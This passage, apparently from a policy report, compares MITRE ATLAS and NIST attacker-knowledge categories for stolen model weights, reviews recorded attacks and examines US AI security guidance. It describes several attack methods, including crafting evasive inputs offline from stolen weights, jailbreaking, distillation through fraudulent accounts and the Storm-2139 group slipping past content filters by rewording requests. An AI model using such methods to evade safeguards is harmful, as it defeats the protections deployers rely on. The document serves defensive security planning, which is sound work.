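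An input that works on the copy may still fail against the victim's filters, and to deliver it the attacker needs another technique from the AI Model Access column, such as using the API or a public product. MITRE notes that attackers may use different levels of access at different points in an attack. A complete record of an attack with stolen weights might therefore contain two access techniques, one for studying the model and one for reaching the deployed system.

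MITRE applies White-Box Optimization only to predictive AI. For language models, the nearest entry is LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which covers ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. These include changing the model's weights and using black-box or white-box algorithms to search for a string of text that has this effect.

### Mitigations before and after a loss

MITRE links only two mitigations to Full AI Model Access, and both are meant to prevent it:

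- Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) restricts who can open the places where an organisation stores its models.
- AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017) keeps models in the cloud instead of putting copies on phones, cameras or other devices that an attacker could get hold of.

Neither helps once the weights are lost. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has a page on *Full AI Model Access* that repeats the ATLAS definition but has no links to defences. MITRE invites readers to contribute the missing information.

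To find measures that still help after a theft, a deployer has to look up what the thief would do next. MITRE links four such mitigations to White-Box Optimization:

- Model hardening (AML.M0003) trains or designs a model so that altered inputs fool it less often.
- Ensembles (AML.M0006) combine the answers of several different models, so that an input that fools one doesn't decide the result.
- Input restoration (AML.M0010) compresses, smooths or otherwise processes an input to disrupt the attacker's changes.
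- Adversarial input detection (AML.M0015) looks for suspicious inputs and blocks them.

How much these defenses help depends on what else the thief has or knows. An ensemble gives more protection if the thief took only one of its models. Input restoration works less well against a thief who knows how it changes the input, and MITRE advises testing it against attackers who take it into account.

MITRE labels all four as measures for predictive AI, so they offer little direct guidance to an agency that runs a language model. The closest equivalents for language models are the mitigations for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Guardrails (AML.M0020) check a model's inputs and outputs. Guidelines (AML.M0021) are instructions to the model, often in the system prompt. Alignment (AML.M0022) is training that steers the model away from unwanted behaviour. A thief who has only the weights can study the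 effects of alignment for as long as they like, but doesn't automatically learn the guidelines or how the guardrails work. Guardrails outside the model are therefore probably more useful after a theft, as long as their design hasn't leaked too.

Query limits (AML.M0004) and logging (AML.M0024) do little against attacks prepared offline. MITRE warns that query limits may not protect against attacks performed on an offline model, and it links logging to API and product access but not to full access. Both measures still apply when the attacker submits the finished input, but by then the attack may need only one query.

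Encryption (AML.M0012) is a borderline case. MITRE links it to the collection of AI files and to intellectual property theft, not to full access. Yet it can still help after an encrypted file is stolen, since a thief without the key can't use the weights. It helps less against an intruder on the machine that runs the model, because the software normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

### Where ATLAS and NIST differ

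NIST and MITRE also use "black-box" differently. MITRE equates black-box access with access through an API. NIST uses the term to describe what an attacker knows, and treats query access as a separate capability. Someone who knows a model's architecture and training data but can reach it only through the API has black-box access in MITRE's sense but is a gray-box attacker in NIST's.

ATLAS has no gray-box technique, although MITRE uses the term in its advice on distributing models, for attackers who have the methods that prepare inputs for the model. ATLAS has separate techniques for discovering a model's general family, its categories and its system prompt. An analyst can list the techniques an attacker used, which is more informative than NIST's single label for every kind of partial knowledge.

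This works less well for knowledge an attacker already had. A former employee who remembers the system prompt doesn't need to discover it, so a list of the employee's actions might not show that they knew it. NIST's approach handles such cases better because it starts from what the attacker knows, however they learned it.

A white-box label in ATLAS doesn't prove that the attacker had the victim's weights. In an exercise against a commercial face identification service, MITRE's testers used a proxy model to design a printed pattern. MITRE recorded this as White-Box Optimization, although its definition of that technique refers to full access to the target model.

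MITRE's July 2026 entry on AI red teaming (AML.M0035) suggests a way to combine the two approaches. It advises testers to state the adversary's aims, capabilities, resources and constraints, to state access and knowledge separately, and to use ATLAS to identify likely actions.

### One document sorter and four adversaries

Suppose a pensions agency fine-tunes a public language model on old letters and uses it to send incoming documents to the right department. The system prompt lists the departments, and a filter screens documents for hidden instructions. An attacker wants false claims to reach a department that approves them with little checking.

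| Adversary | NIST level | ATLAS technique | What the labels hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public who submits documents on the agency's website | Black-box | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | How much of the output the person sees and how often they can try |
| Contractor with API access | Black-box, or gray-box if they know part of the design | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Whether the contractor sees scores, and what they know about the prompt and filter |
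| Someone with the public base model but not the fine-tuned version | Gray-box if they know the agency uses it, otherwise black-box | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001), then Use Pre-Trained Model (AML.T0005.002) | How closely the base model resembles the agency's version |
| Thief with the fine-tuned weights but no training data, system prompt or filters | Gray-box in section 2.1.4, white-box in the wording for evasion | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025), then Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | "Gray-box" hides the ability to calculate attacks on the real model; "full" hides the missing prompt and filter |

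The member of the public and the contractor may have the same NIST level but very different opportunities. The member of the public may learn only which department replies, perhaps weeks later, while the contractor might see a score for every department within a second and try thousands of variations. ATLAS separates the two, but its label for API access doesn't show whether the agency limits queries or returns scores. If the agency also scans paper letters, a member of the public could alter a printed page, which would fit Physical Environment Access.

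The person with the base model is hardest to classify. If θ is the base model's weights and Δ is the changes from fine-tuning, the agency runs f_{θ+Δ}, and this attacker knows θ but not Δ. The closest match is NIST's example of a gray-box attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. This attacker has more than that, because θ may be a good approximation to the deployed weights. The attacker can compute an attack on f_θ and hope that it also works on f_{θ+Δ}, which it may well do if fine-tuning barely changed how the model processes the relevant documents.

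Neither scheme records the size or effect of Δ. MITRE gives the use of a ready-made model as a proxy its lowest rating, Feasible, though it also notes that organisations often train openly available architectures further on private data. The attacker has full access to the base model, so an analyst who writes "full access" needs to say which model they mean. The attacker also needs to know, or guess, which base model the agency chose. A job advertisement or a technical blog post might be enough to work this out.

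The thief doesn't have to guess Δ, because the stolen weights already include it. But without the system prompt, the thief may not know the exact list of departments, and without the filter, they can't check whether it would catch a suspicious document. They could fill some of these gaps by running sample letters through the copy and seeing which department names it produces.

The thief can also submit documents on the agency's website like anyone else, and so can prepare an attack using Full AI Model Access and deliver it through AI-Enabled Product or Service. This combination is more dangerous than either kind of access alone. Testers imitating this attacker would need the fine-tuned weights and an ordinary website account. They should receive the system prompt or the filter's settings only if the agency also wants to plan for an attacker who has those.

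## What recorded attacks show about what attackers knew

Real attackers have to use whatever access they can get, and in the incidents recorded in ATLAS they have done considerable damage without the weights. MITRE's July 2026 data file has 68 case studies. Fifty are exercises, in which researchers or security teams attack a system to show that the attack is possible, and 18 are incidents. MITRE doesn't list Full AI Model Access for any of the incidents.

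### Case studies by type of access

The table counts the case studies by the access technique that MITRE lists for each. It leaves out one case study, AML.CS0067, which describes an exercise against a version of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

| Access technique | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Full AI Model Access | 4 | 0 |
| AI Model Inference API Access | 6 | 2 |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | 12 | 4 |
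| None listed | 27 | 12 |

Two of the exercises also involved Physical Environment Access. The table counts them under their other technique.

In many incidents the attacker wasn't trying to fool a model, which makes the zero less informative. One intruder used OpenAI's API to secretly send commands to malware. Another published a tool for AI agents that secretly copied its users' emails. In the incident at Clearview AI, a face recognition company, security researchers found a badly configured code repository.

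MITRE lists Evade AI Model in only five incidents, and weights would probably have been most useful in those. If the five were a random sample of all evasion attacks, and 45% of such attacks used the victim's weights, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the five did (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For all 18 incidents, a share of about 15% would give the same chance. The sample isn't random, since it depends on what victims notice and what people submit, so the uncertainty is greater than even these loose limits suggest.

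### The four exercises with full access

In 2021 a team from Microsoft Research searched the Google Play store for apps containing deep learning models, downloaded them and extracted the models. The researchers then added a small trigger detector to a model, which made the model give an answer they had chosen whenever the camera saw a certain object. They found 54 vulnerable apps, including some that recognise banknotes or log users in by face. A real attacker would still have had to get the altered app onto victims' phones. MITRE labels this full access, but the paper's title calls the method a "black-box" attack.

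In 2023, a security researcher known as threlfall_hax registered accounts in the names of real companies on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Employees mistook the accounts for official ones, joined them and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace. The researcher also showed that a model file could carry a hidden program that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded the file.

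The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries, which are stores of packaged software, exposed on the internet. About 70% let outsiders change their contents. The researchers downloaded over 20,000 packages without a password and found 1,453 different models in them, including models for recognising faces and identity documents. Trend Micro describes the resulting case study as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classifies it as an exercise. MITRE describes the steps after the download, such as altering the weights and putting the package back, as things an adversary could do.

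In March 2025 the security company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers copied the encrypted ones from the running program after the app decrypted them. MITRE notes that an attacker could use the recovered models to calculate adversarial inputs, but doesn't report that Skyld did so.

None of these four exercises includes the attack that an attacker who has the weights seems best placed to make, which is to calculate an input on a copy of the model and then use it against the unaltered original. The clearest example of this attack in ATLAS is Microsoft's 2020 exercise, which MITRE lists under API access even though the testers stole the model file. They also took the training data, so they came closer than most thieves would to NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker.

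The exercises suggest that weights are sometimes easy to get. The researchers needed an app store, a plausible company name or a search for unprotected storage. If criminals rarely use stolen weights, the difficulty of stealing them is probably not the only reason. Criminals may also lack the skill to use the weights, or have easier ways to get what they want.

### Two frauds against government systems

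Two of the evasion incidents involved government services, and both attackers came in through the same channels as ordinary users.

Two people in Shanghai defrauded the tax system from 2018 onwards. They bought personal details and high-quality face photographs on an online black market and registered accounts in the victims' names. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and modified phones to send these videos to the face recognition service in place of a live camera picture. The pair then sent out invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million, according to MITRE.

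In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. The state relied on the company ID.me to check claimants' identities. The man obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, and wore the same wig for the matching selfie. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid at least $3.4 million. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

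Access to the model's weights would have helped little in either case. The face matcher in California may have worked correctly, because the licence and the selfie showed the same man. The system failed by accepting a forged licence. In Shanghai the attackers had to know that the service would accept video from a modified phone, which is a fact about the system around the model.

### What attackers learned without the weights

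An attacker without the model's weights may still have useful inside knowledge. Several exercises against commercial security products show how much an attacker can learn from the product itself.

In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber attacked a malware detector made by Cylance. They read the company's public talks and patent filings, then switched on detailed logging in their own copy of the product to see how it scored files. They found that a second model could override the first. When they added material from harmless programs to malware, the second model classified it as safe.

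Another team noticed that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. The researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a copy of the filter. They used the copy to find which words improved a message's score, then got malicious emails past the real filter.

In 2021, Kaspersky researchers tested one of the company's own malware detectors. The detector ran on Kaspersky's servers, but the software that turned each file into a list of features ran on the customer's computer, where the researchers could take it apart. They trained a substitute model on those features and modified malware until the substitute classified it as harmless. Most of the modified files also got past the real detector. MITRE describes this as a gray-box scenario.

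These teams knew much more than an ordinary user, and in each case they had learned the useful information from the product. An agency that keeps its model's weights safe could therefore still face a well-informed attacker if it returns detailed scores or installs part of the system on users' machines.

### Phishing pages with blurred logos

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) provides the best-known evidence on real attackers' methods. One of its cases concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted company's website to steal passwords. The detector had marked about 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the paper describes 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these by simple means, such as cropping or blurring a logo.

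ATLAS includes the case as an incident and lists how often each trick appeared. Attackers changed the style of the company's name 25 times, blurred the logo 23 times and used cropping 20 times. The list also includes stretched logos, background patterns and pages with no logo. The counts add up to 147, so if they cover the same 100 examples, some attackers used more than one trick on a page.

The changes fooled the model that compared a page's appearance with known brands, but other components of the detector still identified the pages as phishing. Each component looked for a different sign, such as a login form, so a blurred logo didn't affect all of them.

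The sample is good evidence that attackers use simple methods, but it probably understates sophisticated ones because it consists of pages about which the detector was unsure. A skilled attacker with the detector's weights would aim for a page that the detector confidently accepted, which would not be in the sample. Attackers who made simple changes may still have had inside knowledge, since someone with a copy of the detector could use it to check which of 50 cropped logos worked best.

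### Copied behaviour, stolen accounts and stolen weights

The largest recent case of copying in ATLAS involved about 16 million queries. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. The companies used commercial proxy services to evade Anthropic's ban on sales to China, and they concentrated on abilities such as coding and tool use. MITRE records the case as API access followed by model extraction.

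Distillation did not give the three companies Claude's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a small network using its full-precision numerical outputs, which reveal far more about a model's weights than written answers do.

An imitation can still help with a later attack. In a 2020 exercise, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained a model on the outputs of commercial translation services to imitate them, then used it to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran drop sentences or produce vulgar ones. MITRE's account of the Claude case includes no comparable attack on Claude, and the target was a commercial service, not a government system.

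In other incidents, attackers wanted to use the models, and a stolen account was enough. In 2024 the security company Sysdig found criminals using stolen cloud passwords to run language models at the account owners' expense. It estimated the cost at up to $46,000 a day for one model. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used customers' exposed credentials to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. It got around the content filters partly by rewording blocked requests, for instance by describing a celebrity without giving the name.

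The incident in ATLAS that came closest to a theft of weights involved Ray, a program for running AI work across many machines. Attackers spent at least seven months breaking into Ray clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. Investigators saw several organisations' live workloads on the affected machines, and MITRE writes that adversaries "could" have collected production models. Investigators found evidence of cryptocurrency mining and remote control, but MITRE's account doesn't establish that anyone took a model.

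In March 2023, someone posted a link on a public message board to the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers. ATLAS has no case study of this leak, so its lack of an incident with full access does not mean that no outsider has obtained a developer's weights. Anyone who deployed LLaMA after the leak was running a model that potential attackers could download.

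### Whether to plan for a white-box attacker

One could conclude from these cases that planning for white-box attackers wastes effort. Attackers took $77 million from one government system and $3.4 million from another without access to the model weights. Security staff have limited time, and if they spend it on gradient-based attacks, they may neglect forged documents, leaked passwords and open servers. On this view, an agency should deal with attacks that have already happened before it prepares for attacks known mainly from research.

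This is a sound argument about priorities. An agency that hardens its face matcher against calculated patterns but accepts video from a modified phone has made a poor choice. The argument is weaker as a reason to ignore white-box attackers altogether, because future attackers may not resemble those in the record. The two kinds of planning also need not compete. An agency that runs its own copy of a model already has the weights and can use them to look for weaknesses that outsiders might also find, though an agency that rents a model through an API usually can't.

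#### Preparation that leaves no trace

Supporters of planning for white-box attackers reply that incident records miss work done offline, because investigators usually see only the finished input and must guess how the attacker made it.

How much an empty record tells us depends on how likely each attack was to be recorded. Suppose N attacks used stolen weights, and each independently had a probability d of entering the public record as an attack that did so. The chance that none did is (1 − d)^N. For ten attacks, this is about 60% if d is 5%, so an empty record would be unsurprising. If d is 50%, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and an empty record would be strong evidence against ten such attacks. Nobody has measured d, but it is probably low, because even an investigator who finds a calculated input may be unable to tell whether the attacker used the victim's weights or a substitute model.

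Attackers without the weights can also prepare out of sight, which weakens the reply. When the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, its researchers worked out their prompt by trial and error on a separate copy of the service. The victim organisation would not have seen those attempts, although Microsoft might have. Hidden preparation is therefore a reason to doubt that the record is complete, but not evidence that the missing attackers had the weights.

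#### Thieves who keep quiet

A state that has stolen a model's weights has good reason to hide the theft. If the victim finds out, it may replace the model or add new checks, which would make the stolen weights less useful. An intelligence service might therefore save them for an important operation. The victim may also stay silent, especially if the model has a military use.

This is plausible, but state attackers are sometimes discovered. ATLAS includes malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in 2025 and that has been attributed to APT28, a Russian state-backed group. The malware attacked Ukraine's security and defence sector and used a publicly available language model to write its commands. MITRE also describes a spy operation that Microsoft's investigators uncovered after it had gone unnoticed for several months. In both cases the attackers had to run software on the victim's machines,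 where someone could eventually find it. A thief who has copied a weights file can study it without touching those machines again, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such thefts are discovered.

The reply goes too far if it treats every absence of evidence as evidence of a successful secret. It is better supported by evidence of opportunity. Trend Micro found 1,453 models without needing a password, so at least some organisations leave their weights where a state, or almost anyone else, could take them. The reply is also weaker for agencies that few states would bother to attack, since an intelligence service that wants to keep a theft secret is unlikely to risk exposing it for a false unemployment claim.

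#### Secrecy that fails all at once

If a system is safe only because attackers don't have its weights, a single leak removes that protection everywhere the model is used, and replacing leaked weights is much harder than changing a stolen password.

This holds even if leaks are rare, but shared models are also a risk when attackers have only API access. Systems built on the same model share its vulnerabilities, as MITRE notes in its entry on API access, republished by PromptRiskDB. A leak also doesn't necessarily defeat the whole system. The phishing detector still caught the altered pages after one of its models had failed, and checks that don't depend on any model, such as a clerk's approval of each payment, would still work even if every model were stolen.

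How much an agency should spend then depends on its own circumstances. Let p be the chance that someone obtains the weights and uses them in an attack, ΔL the extra loss compared with an attack without them, and r the share of that extra loss that a precaution would prevent. The precaution is worth its cost c if

p · r · ΔL > c

If the chance p is 1%, the extra loss ΔL is $3 million and a precaution would prevent half of that loss, the agency should spend up to $15,000 on the precaution. For a system that identifies military targets, ΔL could be so large that even a very small p would justify spending much more. ATLAS gives a few figures for losses from attacks made without the weights, but none that can be used to estimate p or ΔL. An agency can estimate part of p by finding out where copies of its model are and who can open them.

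## What government security guidance tells deployers to assume

Few agencies can estimate for themselves how likely someone is to steal a model's weights and use them in an attack, so many will probably rely on official security guidance. US agencies have published or drafted a good deal of this guidance since 2024. It has plenty of advice on keeping attackers from getting the weights, but much less on keeping a system secure once an attacker has them.

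Preventing the theft of model weights and limiting what a thief gains from a stolen copy require different measures. A locked storage vault makes theft less likely but does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen. Having a clerk check every payment leaves a thief with less to gain from a copy but doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

### Four documents and their readers

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) gives the most detailed advice on weights. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for organisations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". It doesn't apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed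 by others, such as an agency that rents a model through an API and so can't lock up or replace the weights.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues at NIST and MITRE (2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping tested backups. For each one, the preliminary draft of the profile proposes a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) and adds advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

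NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its standard catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of systems. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on who can open a file. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, with 11 controls worked out as examples. It planned to release a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). On 20 October, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST renamed the project that day to comply with an executive order, but left earlier documents unchanged.

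The newest document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA and published in October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say some of the practices may also apply to deployers.

The US Defense Department has its own guide to AI cybersecurity risk, and Congress gave the department separate directions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes. The UK has a code of practice on AI cyber security and a related standard from ETSI, a European standards body. A "no" in the table below therefore may not apply to military or British deployers.

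| Question | NSA and partners, 2024 | Megas and colleagues, 2025 draft | NIST overlay outline, January 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA key practices, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the knowledge levels? | No | Not in its entries on governance or risk assessment | No | Its definitions depend on who directed the agent, not on what an attacker knows |
| Does it cite NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS? | ATLAS, as a reference for assessing threats | Both, as example references; ATLAS also as a source of threat information | The taxonomy, to match attacks with controls | Its practices draw on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident response guide |
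| Does it treat weights as an asset to protect? | Yes, in a section of their own | Yes, as part of the models and data to protect | Yes, as part of the model; the project page names weights | Yes, against unauthorised copying |
| Does it tell deployers to assume an adversary has the weights? | No, but it tells them to assume a network breach | Not in its entries on risk assessment | No, but it recognises that leaked information helps attackers | It tells them to expect agents to exploit weaknesses |
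| Does it call for white-box or adaptive testing? | Adversarial and penetration testing, with no stated level of knowledge | Red teaming and adversarial testing, with no stated level in those entries | Threat modelling, with penetration testing proposed | Red teaming of control measures by people and SI |
| Does it cover a running system after a theft? | Not specifically; it covers blocking users, cutting connections and rolling back | Its incident entries cover reduced access, backups, retraining and disabling | No | It covers stopping agents and checking containment before they resume |

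### References and requirements

A document can cite NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS without recommending that readers use them. The NSA and its partners cite ATLAS once in their guidance, as a reference for their advice to assess and document threats. ATLAS lists Full AI Model Access as a technique, but the NSA and its partners don't specifically advise deployers to consider it.

Megas and colleagues cite both works repeatedly, mostly under the heading "Example Informative References", which they describe as supplementary material that informed the draft and that organisations may find useful. Some of these references have little visible connection to the advice beside them. The taxonomy appears next to the entry on understanding an organisation's mission, which advises that "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". Model hardening, one of the few ATLAS mitigations that could still help after a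 theft, appears next to an entry on what stakeholders expect. A reader could follow both entries without hardening a model or considering what an attacker knows.

The draft gives ATLAS a more practical role in two entries on risk assessment. One recommends it as a source of information about threats, and the other recommends it for understanding their impact. An analyst who followed this advice would at least come across attacks by someone with full access, but would still have to decide whether to plan for them.

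The overlay outline uses the taxonomy most systematically. NIST is building the overlays by matching attacks in the 2025 taxonomy with controls in SP 800-53, and each of the 11 examples is labeled with at least one of the taxonomy's attack identifiers. Four are labeled NISTAML.022, the general identifier for evasion, but none is labeled NISTAML.025, the only identifier that specifies a level of attacker knowledge.

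The breadth of the NISTAML.022 tag could affect what an agency accepts as proof of security. One of the four controls with that tag concerns quality metrics, including benchmarks for resistance to known types of attack. NIST doesn't expect an organisation to deploy a model that fails its metrics. A developer could test the model against an attacker who sees only its answers, or one who has its weights. Both tests would fit the tag, but the first is much easier to pass.

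NIST could fix this in the "Assumptions" field that the outline already gives each control. It currently uses the field mainly for what the organisation has in place, such as existing monitoring tools. Adding a line on the attacker's knowledge would let an assessor check the taxonomy's levels. NIST asked for comments on the structure of the overlays, so the final version may differ.

### Reasons for protecting the weights

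The NSA and its partners call the weights "the essence of the AI system". They advise deployers to limit access to a few privileged users and to require two people to act together, which would have made it harder for the contractor in the benefits office example to copy the file without help. They also recommend encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in a separate hardware device and storing the weights in an isolated part of the network.

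Other measures deal with attackers who never open the model file. The agencies recommend that APIs return only the data a task requires, so that outsiders learn less about the model from its answers. They also recommend protecting against side channels. Together, these measures address most of the routes to a model that NIST and MITRE describe.

The agencies' main reason for protecting model weights is that they are expensive to produce, given the computing power, data and algorithmic work that go into an advanced model. This would persuade a developer worried about competitors. A deployer has a further reason to protect the weights, because a thief can use them to calculate attacks on the deployer's own system. The agencies warn that attackers may try to take over deployed AI systems for their own ends, but they don't connect this with stolen weights.

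The reason affects how much protection a model gets. Suppose the benefits office fine-tunes a free public model on a few thousand old claims. The result would cost little to replace, so by the agencies' reasoning its weights don't seem very valuable. But if the model decides which of a million claims a clerk will look at, the weights could be worth a great deal to a fraudster.

Megas and colleagues instead write that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access while running. This measure makes sense for privacy but works less well for evasion. A road-sign classifier trained on photographs of public streets would not count as very sensitive, even though its weights would help an attacker design stickers that fool it.

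In the overlay outline, NIST comes closest to the deployer's own reason. It warns, under a control for preventing exfiltration, that leaked information about a model can lead to "more sophisticated attacks" that stop the model from doing its job. Two of the monitoring controls contain similar warnings. In each case, though, the remedy is to detect or prevent the leak. The exfiltration control lists five attack identifiers, none of them for evasion, the attack that stolen weights most directly help.

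NIST supports this control by quoting its taxonomy: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". The quotation comes from a passage about extracting data from generative models, where an attacker who already knows part of a text can use it to extract the rest. NIST could also have cited the definitions of the three knowledge levels, which apply directly to the predictive systems the outline covers.

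### Assuming a breach and assuming a theft

The NSA and its partners recommend that deployers adopt zero trust, an approach to security that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". A zero-trust network checks each request for access, even when it comes from a user or machine already inside the network. The aim is to find intruders quickly and limit where they can go.

The advice that follows is about spotting unauthorised access, blocking suspicious users and disconnecting the system from outside traffic, although the assumption of a breach arguably covers stolen weights too, since an intruder who has already broken in may have copied them. The contractor with a copy at home makes no requests for the network to check. When the contractor submits a doctored claim, it arrives through the same public website as everyone else's, and the office has no particular reason under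 zero trust to doubt it.

There is a good case for guidance that concentrates on prevention. Take the earlier figures for an agency with a 1% chance (p) of an attack that uses stolen weights and an extra loss (ΔL) of $3 million if it happens. Let a be the share of such attacks that theft prevention stops, and b the share of the remaining damage that other precautions avoid. The expected extra loss is then

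(1 − a)(1 − b) · p · ΔL

With no precautions, the expected loss is $30,000. If prevention stops 90% of the attacks, the loss falls to $3,000. A precaution that halves the damage after a theft then saves another $1,500, compared with $15,000 without the prevention. An agency that can protect its weights well and cheaply should therefore probably do that first.

The argument fails when the weights are already public. If an agency runs an open-weight model without changing it, secure storage can't keep the weights from an adversary, so a is zero for any measure meant to stop theft. Isolated storage still helps prevent an intruder from altering the agency's copy. The NSA and its partners advise deployers to inspect imported models for malicious code before using them, but don't mention that others may have the same model.

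General guidance also has to serve very different organisations. The NSA and its partners say deployers should adapt the advice to their own uses and threats, and a small office with a document summariser may have no reason to prepare for a foreign intelligence service. This is a reasonable defence of letting deployers decide what to assume about attackers, but for networks the same agencies advise all their readers to assume a breach. They could at least have asked deployers to write down whether they assume an attacker has the model's weights.

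The agencies leave much of the matter to the model's developer. They advise deployers to require a threat model from the developer and to use it when choosing safeguards. This advice is useful because the developer usually knows the model best, but the agencies don't specify what the threat model should contain. A developer may be reluctant to volunteer that its product fails against someone who has the weights, so a deployer would have to ask.

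The overlays have a related gap because NIST assumes that the systems they cover are of moderate impact, a federal rating below the one for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Planning for stolen weights is easiest to justify for those higher-impact systems, because ΔL is so large. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption in response to comments.

### Tests against an unspecified attacker

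All four documents recommend testing or threat analysis. The NSA and its partners advise deployers to test a model for vulnerabilities whenever they modify it, using methods such as adversarial testing. They also advise hiring outside experts for audits and penetration tests before deployment. Megas and colleagues recommend adversarial testing before an organisation adopts an outside AI product for cyber defence, and more generally expect organisations to learn from AI red teaming.

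These passages don't specify what the testers should know. An agency could satisfy them by giving an outside firm an ordinary user account for a week, or by ordering a white-box, adaptive test. A certificate that mentions only "adversarial testing" wouldn't show which kind of test was done.

The NSA's readers host the model themselves, so their main difficulty with the stronger test would be finding people skilled enough to run it. An agency whose model runs on a supplier's computers would need the supplier to run the test or let outsiders run it.

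Two examples in NIST's overlay outline show why deployers need to consider the attacker's knowledge separately for each system. In the first, an organisation uses a model to analyse sensor readings and predict when equipment will fail. An attacker with the weights could calculate readings that hide a fault, but would still need a way to feed them to the model, perhaps by tampering with a sensor. Protecting the sensors might help more here than testing against an attacker who has the weights.

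In the second example, a model screens résumés that anyone can submit. Someone with the weights could try thousands of wordings offline, pick the one that scores highest and submit it once. A tester with only an applicant's account would struggle to imitate this, because the employer might reveal nothing except whether the applicant got an interview. A test with the weights would be a much better guide to the risk.

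NIST's outline would allow such a test but doesn't call for one. Under its control on threat modelling, developers should keep their understanding of threats up to date and track weaknesses in the model, data sets and tools. NIST also lists two controls on penetration testing that it may add later. Either would be a natural place to require a test by someone who has the deployed weights.

### When the weights are already gone

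Suppose the benefits office discovers that its former contractor kept a copy of the model. The office's own copy is intact and still works. Its staff consult the guidance to decide what to do.

The NSA and its partners advise deployers to prepare to return quickly to the "last known good state" if someone compromises the system. Megas and colleagues also recommend tested backups of models, training data and settings. These measures help if an attacker has altered the model, but they don't help the benefits office, because the last good version is the one the contractor has. Scanning the model for tampering wouldn't help either, because nobody has tampered with it.

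The office's monitoring may also miss the next stage, the contractor's preparation at home. The NSA and its partners recommend alerts for very frequent or repetitive inputs and for attackers who use the system as an oracle, sending it many queries to learn from the answers. Preparation at home wouldn't trigger these alerts.

In their advice on AI used for cyber defence, Megas and colleagues suggest estimating an incident's size from the damage to the model's integrity, the amount of sensitive data exposed and the time the model was unavailable. The contractor hasn't damaged the model or interrupted the service. Unless the weights reveal something about past claimants, the theft would score very low on all three measures, although the office's risk of fraud may have gone up considerably. Adding a question about what an attacker could now calculate would fix this.

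Some of the advice is more useful. The NSA and its partners want deployers to be able to cut all incoming connections to a model during a major incident. That would stop every claim from reaching the model, including the contractor's, so the office could do it only briefly unless clerks could take over the work. Megas and colleagues recommend reducing a model's access to data, tools and networks after an incident. The office could do this for longer, and it would limit the damage from any attack that got through.

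They also write that recovery may include retraining or disabling AI components, and that organisations should define in advance when to roll one back. This advice concerns AI used for cyber defence, but the benefits office could apply it to its own model and list the theft of weights as a trigger. It would then have decided before the theft who could switch the model off and what would replace it.

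An input that fools the old model may also fool the retrained one. The office can test for this by using its copy of the old weights to craft doctored claims that fool the old model, then measuring how often they also fool the new one. The NSA and its partners already advise a full evaluation, including security tests, before an organisation deploys a new version. This check would fit into that evaluation, but deployers would have to think of it themselves.

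The NSA guidance gives no instructions on whether to keep using a model when someone else is known to have its weights. That decision is hard to make without a plan, since switching off a claims system causes obvious disruption on the first day, while the attack it would prevent may never happen.

### Advice that helps whatever the attacker knows

Some of the guidance protects against an attacker who has the model's weights, even though it doesn't mention one. Megas and colleagues write that "AI output is unpredictable" and that organisations need guardrails and backup plans. The NSA and its partners recommend a human check as a failsafe when organisations update AI systems. In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST goes further and advises designers to treat the output as untrusted if malicious people can reach the model. These precautions limit the harm a wrong answer can do, however the attacker produced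 it.

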